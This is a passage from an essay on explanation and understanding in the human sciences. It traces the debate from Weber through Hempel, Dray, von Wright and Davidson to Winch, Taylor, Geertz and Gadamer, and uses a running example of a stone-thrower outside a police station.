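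He used the same procedure for wars. To explain the campaign of 1866 between Prussia and Austria, a historian must imagine how the commanders Moltke and Benedek would each have acted with full knowledge of both sides' situations. The historian can then attribute the differences between this and what they actually did to bad information, mistakes, temperament or non-strategic considerations. Ideal types need not be rational, though. Weber also constructed types of mystical conduct and of feudal and charismatic rule, and one historical case may partly fit several of them. He preferred types to averages because motives usually differ in kind, as revenge, loyalty and fun do, and so cannot be averaged.

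Weber denied that this method assumes people are mostly rational. He thought most action is half-conscious and driven by impulse or habit, and he warned against rational interpretations where they are out of place. But the panic raises a difficulty he did not discuss. An investor who sells because he expects everyone else to sell may be reasoning well. Weber told the sociologist to assume that people have adequate knowledge of the circumstances, which include what the other investors are about to do. The rational course then depends on how frightened the others are, so the sociologist cannot work it out first and add the fear afterwards.

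### Can the two requirements conflict?

Weber's requirements concern different questions, so they cannot contradict each other, but they can favour different accounts of the same act. Weber conceded that the clearest interpretation is not always the most likely. The man's letter makes revenge for his brother the clearest motive. Police records from many riots might still show that hardly any men with an arrested brother throw stones, and that those who do throw them are mostly standing among neighbours.

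Part of this conflict disappears if we take causal adequacy in Kries's sense. Suppose that three in a hundred men with an arrested brother threw something, compared with one in a hundred otherwise similar men. A throw is still improbable after the arrest, but it is three times as probable as it would otherwise be, which is enough to make the arrest an adequate cause. In his late definition, however, Weber spoke of a probability that events "will always actually occur in the same way". This suggests that a cause must make its effect probable, a test that most motives for unusual acts would fail.

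Even the easier test can't settle a single case. As many as one in three of the stone-throwers with an arrested brother might have thrown something anyway, and the records can't show whether this man is one of them. Weber required a correct explanation of a particular act to identify both the act and its motive correctly and to make the connection between them comprehensible. To identify the motive, the historian has to go back to the letter and the neighbours. The sociologist Theodore Abel later raised this dependence on outside evidence as an objection to the whole method, arguing that interpretation can produce hypotheses but never confirm them.

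### Who decides what makes sense?

Weber defined a motive as a set of meanings that either the person acting or someone watching takes to be a good enough ground for the act. He didn't say what to do when the two disagree. The actor cannot have the last word, because people conceal their motives from themselves. In practice the researcher decides, judging by "our habitual modes of thought and feeling", but Weber left it unclear whose habits these are. For example, a magistrate from the other side of town may find it absurd that a man's staying indoors counts as taking a side, even though it is obvious to people on the man's own street.

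Weber knew that this limits understanding. The further other people's ultimate values are from our own, he wrote, the harder it is to enter into them, and sometimes we must accept them as facts and interpret what follows from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him, he thought that an interpretation can be objectively valid about the means people choose, but never about their ends. A researcher can establish that throwing a stone was a poor way to get a brother out of prison, but whether loyalty is worth a broken window is a question of value. The researcher's own values influence even which ends she thinks worth studying.

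Most of us cannot interpret the actions of school shooters, a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*. We may read the killer's manifesto and know that isolated or depressed people sometimes do such things, and still be unable to see how his motives could be reasons for killing. On Weber's terms we would have a regularity without adequate meaning, yet the killer presumably thought his grounds were good. So whether a regularity is incomprehensible depends partly on the interpreter. An interpreter can sometimes come to understand it by learning more, as the historian did when he talked to the neighbours, but he cannot use a statistical test to determine whether he has understood the motive or only got used to it.

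### Did Weber keep Dilthey's distinction?

Scholars disagree about this. Szántó thinks that Weber became more of a dualist with age. In 1904 Weber had said that knowledge of culture is causal in exactly the same sense as knowledge of individual natural events, and he had used interpretation mainly to assess the cultural significance of things like the spirit of capitalism. By the time of *Economy and Society*, interpretation meant grasping the motives of actors, and he claimed that sociology could achieve something natural scientists never can, since they can observe how cells behave but cannot understand them in this sense. The historian Fritz Ringer, in *Max Weber's Methodology* (1997), instead credits Weber with resolving the tension between interpretation and explanation, partly through singular causal analysis, which traces a particular event or change to the earlier conditions that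 made a difference to it.

Weber's acknowledgements suggest that he was not trying to defend Dilthey. In the prefatory note printed in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English edition of the first part of *Economy and Society*, he refers readers who want to know more about understanding to the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers and the philosophers Heinrich Rickert and Georg Simmel, and does not mention Dilthey. Apel believes that the contrast between explanation and understanding reached Weber through Windelband and Rickert, who had already objected to the psychology in Dilthey's early work.

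Szántó and Ringer are both partly right, because the distinction concerns aim as well as method. Weber kept a difference in aim, since only students of human action have meanings to grasp, but he gave up the idea that this aim exempts them from testing causal claims as other scientists do. He also admitted that the additional understanding sociologists gain comes with results that are more hypothetical and fragmentary than those of natural science. Dilthey held in 1894 that we explain nature and understand mental life, whereas Weber's sociologist has to both explain and understand the same action.

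This combination depends on Weber's undefended assumption, built into his definitions, that a motive is both a reason that makes sense of an act and one of its causes. Several analytic philosophers who later took up the dispute denied that a motive could be both.

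## Are human actions explained by laws or by reasons?

Weber assumed that a motive can make sense of an act and also help to cause it. From the 1940s to the 1970s, philosophers writing in English argued over whether a motive can do both. Carl Hempel held that historians explain actions the way physicists explain eclipses, by deriving them from general laws. R. G. Collingwood and William Dray argued instead that historians explain an action by giving the agent's reasons, and Georg Henrik von Wright denied that reasons are causes. Donald Davidson agreed that we can give someone's reasons without knowing any law, but he argued that the reasons still cause the action.

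### The covering-law model

Hempel (1905–1997) studied physics, mathematics and philosophy in Germany, left as Hitler's power grew, and spent most of his career in the United States. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, he was the principal proponent of the covering-law model, on which explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and prior conditions.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, begin with a thermometer. When someone dips it into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment and then rises fast. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass does. This account combines particular facts (the tube is glass, it contains mercury, the water is hot) with general laws about how materials conduct heat and expand. Hempel and Oppenheim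 gave all such explanations the same form:

```
C1, C2, ..., Ck      particular conditions
L1, L2, ..., Lr      general laws
--------------------------------------------
E                    the event to be explained
```

The line means that E follows logically from the statements above it, so nobody can accept them all and deny E without self-contradiction. The derivation must need the laws, and the statements must be true and testable by experiment or observation. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence that the statements were true, but then an account could be a correct explanation until new evidence came in, whereas we would normally say that it had been wrong all along.

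They concluded from this form that an explanation is incomplete if it would not have allowed someone to predict E. If E follows from the conditions and laws, anyone who had known them in time could have predicted it. Their example is the statement that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed. Many cars with burst tyres stay upright, so something is missing from the explanation.

### Hempel's claim about history

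Hempel had already applied the model to history in "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942). He granted that some historians are mainly interested in particular events, but insisted that general laws have "quite analogous functions in history and in the natural sciences". Historians rarely state such laws. Hempel thought this was partly because the laws are too familiar to mention, and partly because they are hard to word precisely without making them false. So a historian usually offers what Hempel called an explanation sketch, a vague indication of laws and conditions that further research would have to fill in.

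Dray's *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), which made "covering law" the usual name for the model, collects examples of the laws the model's defenders had in mind. Karl Popper, who claimed to have published the model first, explained the partition of Poland in 1772 by the combined strength of Russia, Prussia and Austria. He thought this explanation tacitly used a law that when two armies are about equally well armed and led, one with far fewer men never wins. Hempel explained why farmers left the Dust Bowl for California by citing drought, sandstorms and a law that populations tend to migrate to regions with better living conditions.

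Hempel and Oppenheim treated motives as conditions like any others. They argued that the desire for a goal exists before the act, so the desire belongs among the conditions even though the goal itself lies in the future and cannot cause the act. Motives cannot be observed directly, but neither can the electric charges that physicists use to explain why two metal spheres attract each other, which have to be detected by indirect tests. Because it is easy to invent a motive after the event, Hempel and Oppenheim asked for independent evidence of the motive and for a law connecting motives of that kind with acts of that kind.

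This left a modest role for empathy. In Hempel's account, the historian imagines himself in the other person's place, asks what he would have done, turns the answer into a general rule and applies the rule to the case. Hempel called this "essentially a heuristic device", a way of finding hypotheses. The historian still has to show that the rule is true. He also does not need empathy, because someone who cannot imagine being a paranoid ruler may still explain the ruler's conduct from what psychologists know about paranoia.

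### Abel's neighbour

The sociologist Theodore Abel tried to specify what people do when they claim to understand behaviour in this way. In "The Operation Called *Verstehen*" (1948), he describes a sudden cold spell in April. He sees his neighbour get up from his desk, chop some wood, carry it indoors, light a fire and go back to his writing. Abel concludes that the man felt cold and lit the fire to get warm, though he saw neither the feeling nor the purpose. He translates the fall in temperature into a feeling of cold, and the fire into a wish for warmth. He then connects the two with a rule he knows from his own life, that people who are cold try to get warm. He calls such rules behaviour maxims.

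Abel found the same steps in the work of social scientists. Suppose that in a farming district fewer people marry in years when the harvest fails. A sociologist interprets the failed harvest as a cause of anxiety and the postponed weddings as a reluctance to take on commitments, then applies the maxim that anxious people avoid new commitments. The figures now make sense to her, but she has no more evidence for the connection than she had before.

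Abel concluded that the operation relieves our unease about unfamiliar behaviour and supplies hunches, but verifies nothing. He thought it does not add to our knowledge because it only applies what we already know from personal experience. The harvest example supports him on verification. If marriages had risen in bad years, the sociologist could have said that anxious people look for security in marriage, and she would have found this just as understandable. Since she could make sense of either result, she cannot use the operation to work out which to expect.

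The philosopher Thomas McCarthy borrowed Abel's title for his reply, *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1974). He observes that philosophers influenced by logical positivism usually discussed understanding only to play down its importance, and argues that they looked for it at the wrong stage. Abel asks what understanding contributes once we have the two things to be connected, such as harvests and marriages. McCarthy replies that we need it earlier, to identify what we are trying to explain. A camera would record people in a room, some words and a signature. To count this as a marriage, the sociologist has to know what the people themselves are doing by those words, which she cannot learn from a thermometer or scale. Abel's description of his neighbour already relies on this kind of knowledge, since "lighting a fire" states what the man was trying to do.

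McCarthy's point survives the objection that every science needs concepts to identify its objects, even geology, where one must learn to recognise a fault line. Rocks have faults whether or not anyone has the concept, whereas there would be no marriages in a district where nobody had the idea of marrying, a difference the philosopher Peter Winch emphasised. Interpretations still need testing, and McCarthy said that they can be tested much like any other hypothesis. If a group's activity follows certain rules, we can predict what its members will do when the rules apply. When the prediction fails, the interpretation may be wrong or something may have interfered. The interpretation may also be right and somebody may have broken a rule, a possibility that physicists never have to consider.

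### The thing to have done

Hempel's other opponents defended historians' ordinary explanations of particular people. The best known was Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher who was also an archaeologist of Roman Britain. In *The Idea of History* (1946), he distinguished the outside of an event from its inside. The outside of Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon is the movement of Caesar and some men across a river, and the inside is his defiance of the law of the Republic. A historian discovers the inside by re-enacting Caesar's thought, which means thinking through the problem Caesar faced and how he meant to solve it. Popper had explained the same crossing by Caesar's ambition and energy, together with some trivial laws of psychology. Collingwood thought that such laws add nothing, because to discover the thought behind an act "is already to understand it". He argued that physicists need generalisations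 because they only perceive their objects, which is different from understanding them.

Collingwood sometimes wrote as if the historian grasped Caesar's thought directly. The philosopher W. H. Walsh objected that historians reach it by interpreting documents, using general knowledge of human beings. Dray accepted that historians rely on evidence and can be mistaken, but he wanted to preserve a different claim of Collingwood's, about what we are asking for when we ask why somebody did something.

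His main example comes from the historian G. M. Trevelyan. In the summer of 1688, Louis XIV stopped threatening Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England. Trevelyan called this the greatest mistake of Louis's life and asked why he made it. Louis was annoyed with James II, who had just refused his help. Louis also calculated that even if William landed, England would fall into a long civil war, and that he could meanwhile conquer Europe at leisure. Trevelyan explains the decision by reconstructing this calculation, without citing any law about kings. We can see that withdrawing the pressure would have been sensible if England had been as Louis supposed.

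Dray called this a rational explanation. It aims to show that the act was "the thing to have done" for the reasons given, whereas a law would show only that people generally do it. The agent need not have gone through the calculation in words, as long as he could have given it if asked to account for himself. He may also have been wrong about the facts, as Louis was, or have had aims and principles that we reject. The historian starts by assuming that the agent was like himself, and brings in strange beliefs or purposes only where the evidence shows them, until the calculation matches the act. If the historian knows the reasons the agent gave but still cannot see how they would recommend the act to someone with those beliefs and purposes, he has not explained it.

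Dray separated two claims about empathy. One is that we must put ourselves in someone's position to *find out* why he acted, and Hempel's criticism applies to that claim. The other is that we must do so to *understand* why he acted. This second claim concerns what counts as an explanation, however we got the information. A historian of Disraeli reads his letters, dispatches and speeches like any other careful researcher, but he reads them to see the problem as Disraeli saw it rather than to collect conditions that fall under a law.

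### Which law?

Dray also argued that the laws Hempel wanted either do not follow from historians' explanations or do not explain anything. His example in the chapter *The Doctrine of Implicit Law* is the statement that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed France. The obvious law is that rulers who ignore their subjects' interests become unpopular. A historian can reject this law, perhaps because she knows of a ruinous king whose people adored him, and still stand by what she said about Louis. The philosopher can make the law vaguer until nothing could count against it, but then the historian commits herself to nothing of interest by accepting it. He can also add "usually" to the law, but Dray doubted that such a law could explain a single case, because it would also have been compatible with Louis dying popular.

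Hempel argued in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965) that some explanations show only that an event was highly probable. He denied that these were failed deductions, since physicists had come to accept statistical laws as basic laws of nature. So a law that holds only usually can still explain an event, provided we know roughly how often it holds, which historians almost never do.

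Hempel himself thought that many of their explanations were only partial. His example was a slip of the pen by Freud, who wrote "October 20th" on notes he was dating in September. Freud explained the slip by his wish that October would come, because a patient was due on that day and he had little work. But his theory implied at most that any slip he made would express some such wish, not that he would make this particular slip. Revenge only partly explains the stone-throwing, for much the same reason. It gives us reason to expect some hostile act, but does not explain why the man threw a stone instead of shouting.

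Dray had a further reason for thinking that historians do without laws. In one of his examples, Disraeli attacked Peel because Peel was ruining the landed class. Dray agreed that a good reason is in a sense general, since Disraeli's reason would also be a reason for anybody sufficiently like him in a similar situation. But he called this generality a principle of action, because it concerns what to do and not what people in fact do. If someone just like Disraeli had kept quiet in such a situation, this would refute a law about how such people behave, but the principle could still hold, because he might have failed to do what he had good reason to do.

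A historian's wording often fits either an explanation by laws or one by reasons. Trevelyan wrote that it was no wonder King William, who had weak lungs, lived outside smoky London when he could. He might have meant that anyone with weak lungs would have done so, or that any sensible person in his position would. Dray admitted that the sentence allows both readings. Neither side could win by quoting historians, so they argued instead about what such explanations need in order to be good.

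### Is rationality one more premise?

Hempel answered Dray by writing out his kind of explanation as an argument:

1. A was in a situation of kind C.
2. In a situation of kind C, the thing to do is x.
3. Therefore, A did x.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises only give a reason to think that x was a good idea, and people often fail to act on good ideas. Hempel said that to reach the conclusion, one must add that A was a rational agent at the time, and that a rational agent in situation C will probably do x. The first premise is a factual statement about A that needs evidence. Hempel regarded the second as a general law. If he was right, Dray's explanations were covering-law explanations with the laws left out.

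Dray began a reply in his book. He held that we presume people act for sufficient reasons until we find contrary evidence in a particular case. He did not regard this presumption as a law because we did not arrive at it by counting cases.

Hempel's objection to the argument as Dray left it seems to me unanswerable. Suppose the man outside the police station had concussion, and would have thrown whatever was in his hand at whatever was in front of him. His brother's arrest would make the throw reasonable but would not explain it. So a rational explanation depends on a fact about the agent's state. That fact is odd to test, because we judge whether someone is rational by whether he does what makes sense given his beliefs and aims, and we learn about his beliefs and aims largely from what he does.

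In the introduction to his collection *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) describes a norm of rationality as central to attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to anyone, and says that he disagrees with Hempel about the role of empirical laws in explaining actions. If an action makes no sense given what a historian thinks the person believed, she will usually change her mind about his beliefs before she decides that he was irrational. A physicist may also revise her estimate of what a metal contains when it expands less than expected, but she does not do so to make the metal seem rational.

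### Von Wright's syllogism

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave the argument for reasons its strictest form in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). He accepted the covering-law model for natural science and proposed a different one for history and the social sciences, the practical syllogism. Apart from some refinements, it runs like this:

1. X intends to bring P about.
2. X thinks that he will not bring P about unless he does A.
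3. Therefore, X sets himself to do A.

Abel's neighbour intends to get warm and thinks he won't unless he lights a fire, so he sets about lighting one. Neither premise of this syllogism is a law. Raatikainen's *Explanation and Understanding Revisited* reports that von Wright argued the explanation doesn't depend on an unstated law either. Von Wright also assumed that causes require laws. If the intention caused the action, there would have to be a law connecting intentions of that kind with actions of that kind, and the syllogism would really be a covering-law explanation.

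Von Wright's main reason for denying that intentions are causes was the logical connection argument. Philosophers since Hume have held that a cause and its effect are logically independent. We can describe a spark without mentioning an explosion, and only experience teaches us that one leads to the other. But we cannot say what an intention to light a fire is without mentioning the lighting of a fire. According to Schumann, in *Von Wright's theory of action and the "Logical Connection Argument"*, this is roughly the American philosopher A. I. Melden's version, and von Wright thought the argument would succeed if stated correctly.

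Von Wright's own version of the argument concerns how we verify intentions and actions. To establish that the neighbour set himself to light a fire, and was not just tidying logs, we have to establish that he intended to get warm and thought a fire was the way to do it. To establish that intention and belief, we have to look at what he sets himself to do. Von Wright concluded that we cannot verify the premises about intention and belief without the conclusion about action, or the reverse, and that the link between them is therefore conceptual.

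This shows less than he wanted. For a long time physicists measured temperature by how much mercury expanded, but they needed temperature measurements to find out how mercury expands. Temperature and expansion were therefore hard to check separately, yet heat still makes mercury expand. *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990) goes further and argues that his syllogism is itself a law-like causal principle.

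### Having a reason and acting on it

The American philosopher Davidson had attacked the logical connection argument in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), eight years before von Wright's book. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers then thought that reasons could not cause anything. In their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not mean that the decision caused the kneeling.

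Davidson's reply depends on the fact that we can describe one event in many ways. In his example, a man comes home and flips a switch. In doing so, he turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, warns a burglar. Davidson counted this as one action under four descriptions. Causation holds between events, however we describe them, while logical connections hold between descriptions. If a spark caused an explosion, we can call the spark "the cause of the explosion". The sentence "the cause of the explosion caused the explosion" is then true by virtue of its words alone, but the spark still caused the explosion. Likewise, the phrase "the intention to light a fire" may contain a description of the action, and the intention may still cause that action.

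Davidson argued that one event can cause another even if no law connects them under the descriptions we use. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's paper causes a disaster reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, there is no law that events reported on page 5 cause events reported on page 13. A law may still connect the two when they are described in terms of the weather and the strength of buildings. Davidson thought that a strict law always covers a cause and its effect, but that no strict law uses words like "belief" and "wish". He concluded that beliefs and wishes which cause actions must also be physical events, which laws cover under their physical descriptions. He called this position anomalous monism, "anomalous" because no strict law covers events described in psychological terms. It allowed him to agree with Hempel that reasons are causes and with Dray that historians do not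 need laws about them.

None of this shows that reasons actually are causes. Davidson had a separate argument for that, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* describes. We often have several reasons for doing what we did but act on only one of them. A person can have a good reason for an act and perform it, but not for that reason. Fitting the act is therefore not enough to connect a reason to it, and Davidson thought the only plausible connection was that the reason caused the act.

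### One throw, four explanations

The man with the stone is an example of this problem. He had two reasons to throw it: the police had held his brother in that station, and the neighbours were watching to see whose side he was on.

Hempel would ask for the conditions and the laws. The conditions include the arrest, the crowd and the stones lying about. Most men in such conditions don't throw stones, so the law must be statistical, and since nobody has the figures, the historian has only a sketch of an explanation. The second motive would not trouble Hempel. He argued that if a copper rod is heated and stretched at the same time, either the heating or the stretching is enough to explain why it got longer. He denied that either explanation is incomplete, unless we also want to know by how much the rod lengthened. By this standard, the historian could explain the throw by either motive alone,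 provided that she had a law for each.

Dray would ask her to reconstruct how the man might have justified himself. He might have said that the police had wronged his family, that the street was at last standing up to them, and that one stone was the least he owed his brother. She can follow that reasoning, but she can also follow the other calculation, in which a man who has to go on living there cannot risk looking like a friend of the police. Each shows that, from his point of view, throwing the stone was the thing to have done.

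Von Wright's syllogism can also be constructed in two ways. In one version, the man intends to take revenge on the police, and in the other, he intends to keep his neighbours' respect. In both, he thinks that he must throw something to do it, and the same conclusion follows.

Davidson would point out that the historian still does not know why the man threw the stone. Perhaps he had stopped being angry about the arrest and threw it only because someone in the crowd called his name. Then his brother's arrest gave him a reason to throw it, but not the reason he acted on. Whether he threw it out of anger or because he heard his name, he had the same reasons and made the same throw, so the difference must lie in what caused him to throw it.

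Dray and von Wright can answer that the man's reason depends on what he was aiming at, and that this would show in how he went about it. If he wanted revenge, he would have waited for the sergeant who arrested his brother. If he wanted his neighbours to see him, he would have looked round first. Such signs are worth looking for, and the historian may well find them on somebody's phone. But both conditionals are claims about what the man would have done had things been different. Most philosophers now regard such claims as the mark of a cause, so I think the answer works because it reintroduces causes.

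### What the argument settled

Nobody in the later exchange argued that empathy could confirm anything. Dray said that a historian's ability to work through a calculation does not show that the agent made it. Hempel and Abel's view prevailed on this point, though Weber had already conceded it.

Raatikainen describes two objections to the covering-law model that most philosophers of science now accept. First, a law can connect two events when neither causes the other. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, but falling air pressure causes both. Second, biologists and doctors regularly give causal explanations, although their subjects have hardly any strict laws. Many philosophers now follow James Woodward, who holds roughly that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. This account requires no law connecting the two. It descends from von Wright's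 suggestion in *Explanation and Understanding* that a cause is something we could do to bring about the effect.

Von Wright combined two views of causation, and the one that has lasted removes his main reason for denying that motives are causes. Raatikainen gives the example of a king who declares war because he wrongly believes that a neighbouring country is about to invade. If the king would not have declared war without the belief, the belief was a cause, whether or not any law links such beliefs to declarations of war. Raatikainen reads historians' accounts of the Club War, a Finnish peasant uprising of 1596, in the same way.

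Most philosophers of action now accept Davidson's conclusion that reasons explain actions causally, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as dominant. But Margolis (1991), in *Farewell to Davidson's theory of action*, calls Davidson's theory entirely untenable and thinks von Wright kept open a worthwhile alternative. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that Davidson's answer has made it hard to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation. When the man throws the stone, he is thinking about his brother, not about the beliefs and desires that Davidson says caused the throw.

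Davidson himself raised a harder problem in a 1973 paper. He imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His wish and his belief made letting go reasonable, and they caused it, but he did not let go on purpose. For an act to be intentional, then, the reason has to cause it in the right way, and Davidson came to think that nobody could say what the right way is without using the notion of intention. He therefore gave up his 1963 hope of defining intentional action in terms of causes and reasons.

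The climber example also shows why Davidson did not simply return to Hempel. Davidson always required that a reason both cause the act and fit it under the description we are explaining. This is close to Weber's pair of requirements, except that Davidson's causal requirement concerns a particular person on a particular occasion rather than what such people probably do.

Both requirements presuppose a description of the act. Davidson's man flips a switch, Abel's neighbour lights a fire, and the man outside the police station throws a stone at the police. In each case, the philosopher tells us at the outset what the person is doing. For a historian, establishing this may be the difficult part. If the crowd had come from a funeral, and people in that street had always broken a window for their dead, she could be right that grief caused the man to throw the stone and still not know what he had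 done until she learned of the custom.

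## What does it take to understand a text or a way of life?

If people in the thrower's street do break one window after every funeral, the historian can learn this without knowing the man's private thoughts. The custom existed before he was born. In a town without it, he could have thrown the same stone with the same grief, but he would not have been following a mourning custom.

From the 1950s on, a number of philosophers and anthropologists argued that interpreters should look for meaning in the rules, practices and language that people share, not in the inner life of individuals, as the young Dilthey had, or in their thoughts, as Collingwood had. Dilthey himself had moved partly toward this view with his idea of objective spirit. English-speaking writers mostly came to it through Ludwig Wittgenstein, who rejected the picture of the mind as a private room that only its owner can see into.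 As Hacker explains, we take "I know I am in pain" to report a piece of knowledge, although it adds only emphasis to "I am in pain". If people do not learn about their own minds by looking inward, an interpreter who has only their words and deeds is not missing the real evidence.

### Winch on rules

Peter Winch worked out what this meant for social science in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). Pettit (2000) reconstructs the argument in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*. To think that Everest is a mountain, a person must be able to recognise Everest again and to count other things as mountains too. She can get this wrong, so there must be a rule that makes some uses of the word correct and others mistaken. People also need concepts to act on purpose. Winch's example is a voter, who must live in a country with a parliament and have some idea of how his vote is connected with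 the government that takes office afterwards. An observer who doesn't know the rules therefore doesn't know what the voter is doing, even if the voter does it regularly.

People can follow a rule without being able to state it. Winch's test for whether they are following one is whether there is a right and a wrong way of doing the thing. Perhaps nobody in the thrower's street has ever put the custom into words, but if a boy picks the widow's window, a neighbour takes the stone from him. Winch also thought that people could not grasp all their rules as formulas, and he used a story by Lewis Carroll to show why. A tortoise accepts that p is true, and that if p is true then q is true, but he won't conclude q until Achilles grants him a further premise, that q follows from the first two. He then wants another premise connecting all three with q, and so on for ever. At some point one has to draw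 the conclusion without a further premise. In the same way, an observer with a complete rulebook would still have to learn how people apply it.

Winch concluded that an observer must be able to take part in a way of life, at least in imagination, to understand it. He remarked that someone could know the statistical probability of every Chinese word without realising that Chinese is a language. A sociologist of religion has to use the worshippers' own criteria for what counts as prayer or sin, much as a scientist shares standards with her colleagues. Winch applied this idea to witchcraft in a 1964 essay. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog report in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea* that he saw belief in witchcraft as one of many human ways of dealing with conflict and misfortune, not as a primitive substitute for science.

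Pettit accepts most of this, but he questions Winch's claim that rules require other people. Winch argued that someone who alone decided whether he had used a word correctly could never be wrong. Pettit replies that a solitary person might learn to tell good conditions for judging from bad ones, and so treat what she had said in bad light as possibly mistaken. He is much less convinced by Winch's claims about whole societies, for instance that discovering a social regularity is more like spelling out a rule of reasoning than making a scientific discovery. The riot supports Pettit here, because knowing the custom lets the historian see why a window broke, but not why this funeral ended in a riot when the last twelve ended with a single broken pane.

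### Taylor and the missing bedrock

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that brute data cannot settle why people riot. By brute data he meant data that nobody can challenge by offering another reading of them. Rioters may want to get a hearing or redress a humiliation, or they may act out of blind anger or because they recover a sense of dignity in revolt.

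Many political scientists of the time hoped to build their subject on data such as counts of votes and arrests. They treated what politics meant to people as more data of this kind, gathered from individuals' answers to questionnaires. Taylor objected that some meanings lie in shared practices rather than in anyone's opinions. His main example is negotiation. People can break off talks or bargain in bad faith only if they have a practice in which separate parties freely enter into agreements. He contrasted this with the traditional Japanese village, whose members are said to have valued unanimity so highly that two parties openly pressing opposed interests would have destroyed it. The villagers had no practice of bargaining in our sense, so they had no opinion of it. Taylor compared this to chess. If we suspend the rule for how the queen moves, we can still push pieces around a board, but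 we are no longer playing chess.

Taylor called such meanings intersubjective and insisted that sharing them is different from agreeing. He thought the Reformation and the American Civil War were so bitter because each side fully understood the other.

An interpreter can support a reading of such a practice only with further readings. This is the hermeneutic circle again, which Taylor illustrated with shame. To explain shame, we describe humiliating situations and the wish to hide. But hiding out of shame differs from hiding from a gunman, and only someone who already knows what shame is can tell the difference. If none of this makes sense to an outsider, we have no neutral starting point from which to persuade him. Taylor accepted that the right answer to "I don't understand" may therefore be "change yourself", though he knew this was scandalous by scientific standards.

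Charles Taylor allowed that once we take the practice of voting for granted, we can treat the fact that someone voted Liberal as a brute datum. He argued that interpretation becomes unavoidable when we ask what the practice itself is.

### Winks and sheep

The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz gave this idea its most famous illustration, which he took from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Thick Description*, Geertz (1973) asks us to imagine two boys who each rapidly close and open one eye. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend, but a camera would record the same movement. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends and, unsure of his talent, practises in front of a mirror. The original winker may also have been faking, to make outsiders believe in a conspiracy that didn't exist. A thin description covers only the movement of each boy's eyelid, while a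 thick description would include, if the wink was faked, that the boy at the mirror is rehearsing a parody of a friend's fake wink. To give a thick description, an observer has to know the codes that make winking, faking and mocking possible.

Geertz then told a story from his field notes. In 1912, in the highlands of Morocco, robbers attacked a Jewish trader called Cohen and killed two visitors who were with him. Cohen had a trade pact with a local sheikh. He rode out with the sheikh and a few armed men and stole the herds of the robbers' tribe. The tribesmen came after them ready to fight, but when they saw who the thieves were, they negotiated instead and agreed on damages of five hundred sheep. Cohen picked out the best animals. The French, who had only just arrived, took him for a spy, imprisoned him and kept the sheep. What Cohen and the Berbers had treated as the proper way to claim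 compensation looked to the French like dealings with rebels.

When Geertz wrote this down in 1968, he was interpreting his informant's interpretation of events that the people involved had themselves interpreted. Anthropologists' data, he wrote, are "our own constructions of other people's constructions". He still thought that culture and its meanings are public rather than hidden in people's heads. He compared culture to a Beethoven quartet, which anyone can listen to, even though it is not the score, the players' skill or anyone's beliefs about music.

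### Gadamer on what the interpreter brings

Winch, Taylor and Geertz were mainly concerned with what an interpreter has to learn, whereas the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer asked what she already brings to the task. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he argued that she always brings prior judgements and would understand nothing without them. The German word, *Vorurteil*, means prejudice, but its parts mean only a judgement made beforehand, and Gadamer blamed the Enlightenment for reducing the word to its negative sense. Someone who opens a letter, for example, expects it to be coherent and to tell her something true. These expectations let her notice when a sentence does not fit, and she then goes back and revises what she thought. Gadamer wanted readers to open their prior judgements to revision in this way, but he denied that they could discard them all before they began to read.

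Gadamer's criticism of Dilthey follows from this. Dilthey had taught that every human being is formed by a particular time and place, but he still hoped that historians would reach universally valid knowledge of the past, as though knowing their own historical position could free them from it. Gadamer thought Dilthey had kept an ideal of objectivity that belonged to the natural sciences, and that he was wrong to treat texts mainly as expressions of the life behind them. Someone who reads Plato on justice should want to know whether Plato is right. Gadamer held that we explain a text by its author's opinions and circumstances only when we have failed to see how it could be true.

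Gadamer concluded that the meaning of a text always goes beyond what its author had in mind. Suppose a constitution forbids cruel punishments, and two centuries later a judge must decide whether this rules out years of solitary confinement. The people who drafted it may never have considered the question. Gadamer took such a judge as a model for every interpreter, because she finds out more of what the law means by working out what it requires in this case, rather than establishing its meaning first and then applying it. Later readers also belong to a history that the text has helped to shape. For example, hardly anyone now comes to the story of Oedipus without some idea of what Sigmund Freud made of it.

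Gadamer described understanding as a fusion of horizons, in which neither side simply adopts the other's view. A person's horizon is the set of questions and assumptions available to her at a given time. The historian of the riot starts out assuming that a broken window is damage. She asks the neighbours what windows have to do with death, and they tell her that when a house has lost someone, the street should not stay whole. She doesn't come to believe this, but she now has the idea that people might owe one another a kind of damage. The neighbours had never needed to spell this idea out, because nobody had asked them.

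The American critic E. D. Hirsch objected in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that Gadamer leaves readers without a standard of correctness. Hirsch held that a text means what its author meant, and that only its significance for later readers changes. Gadamer had written that later readers understand a text differently rather than better, which makes it hard to say when someone has misunderstood it. Hirsch's standard works for the man's letter to his brother. It works less well for a constitution, which many people drafted and voted for with different intentions, and hardly at all for a myth, which may have no author.

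### Can a tradition deceive the people who live in it?

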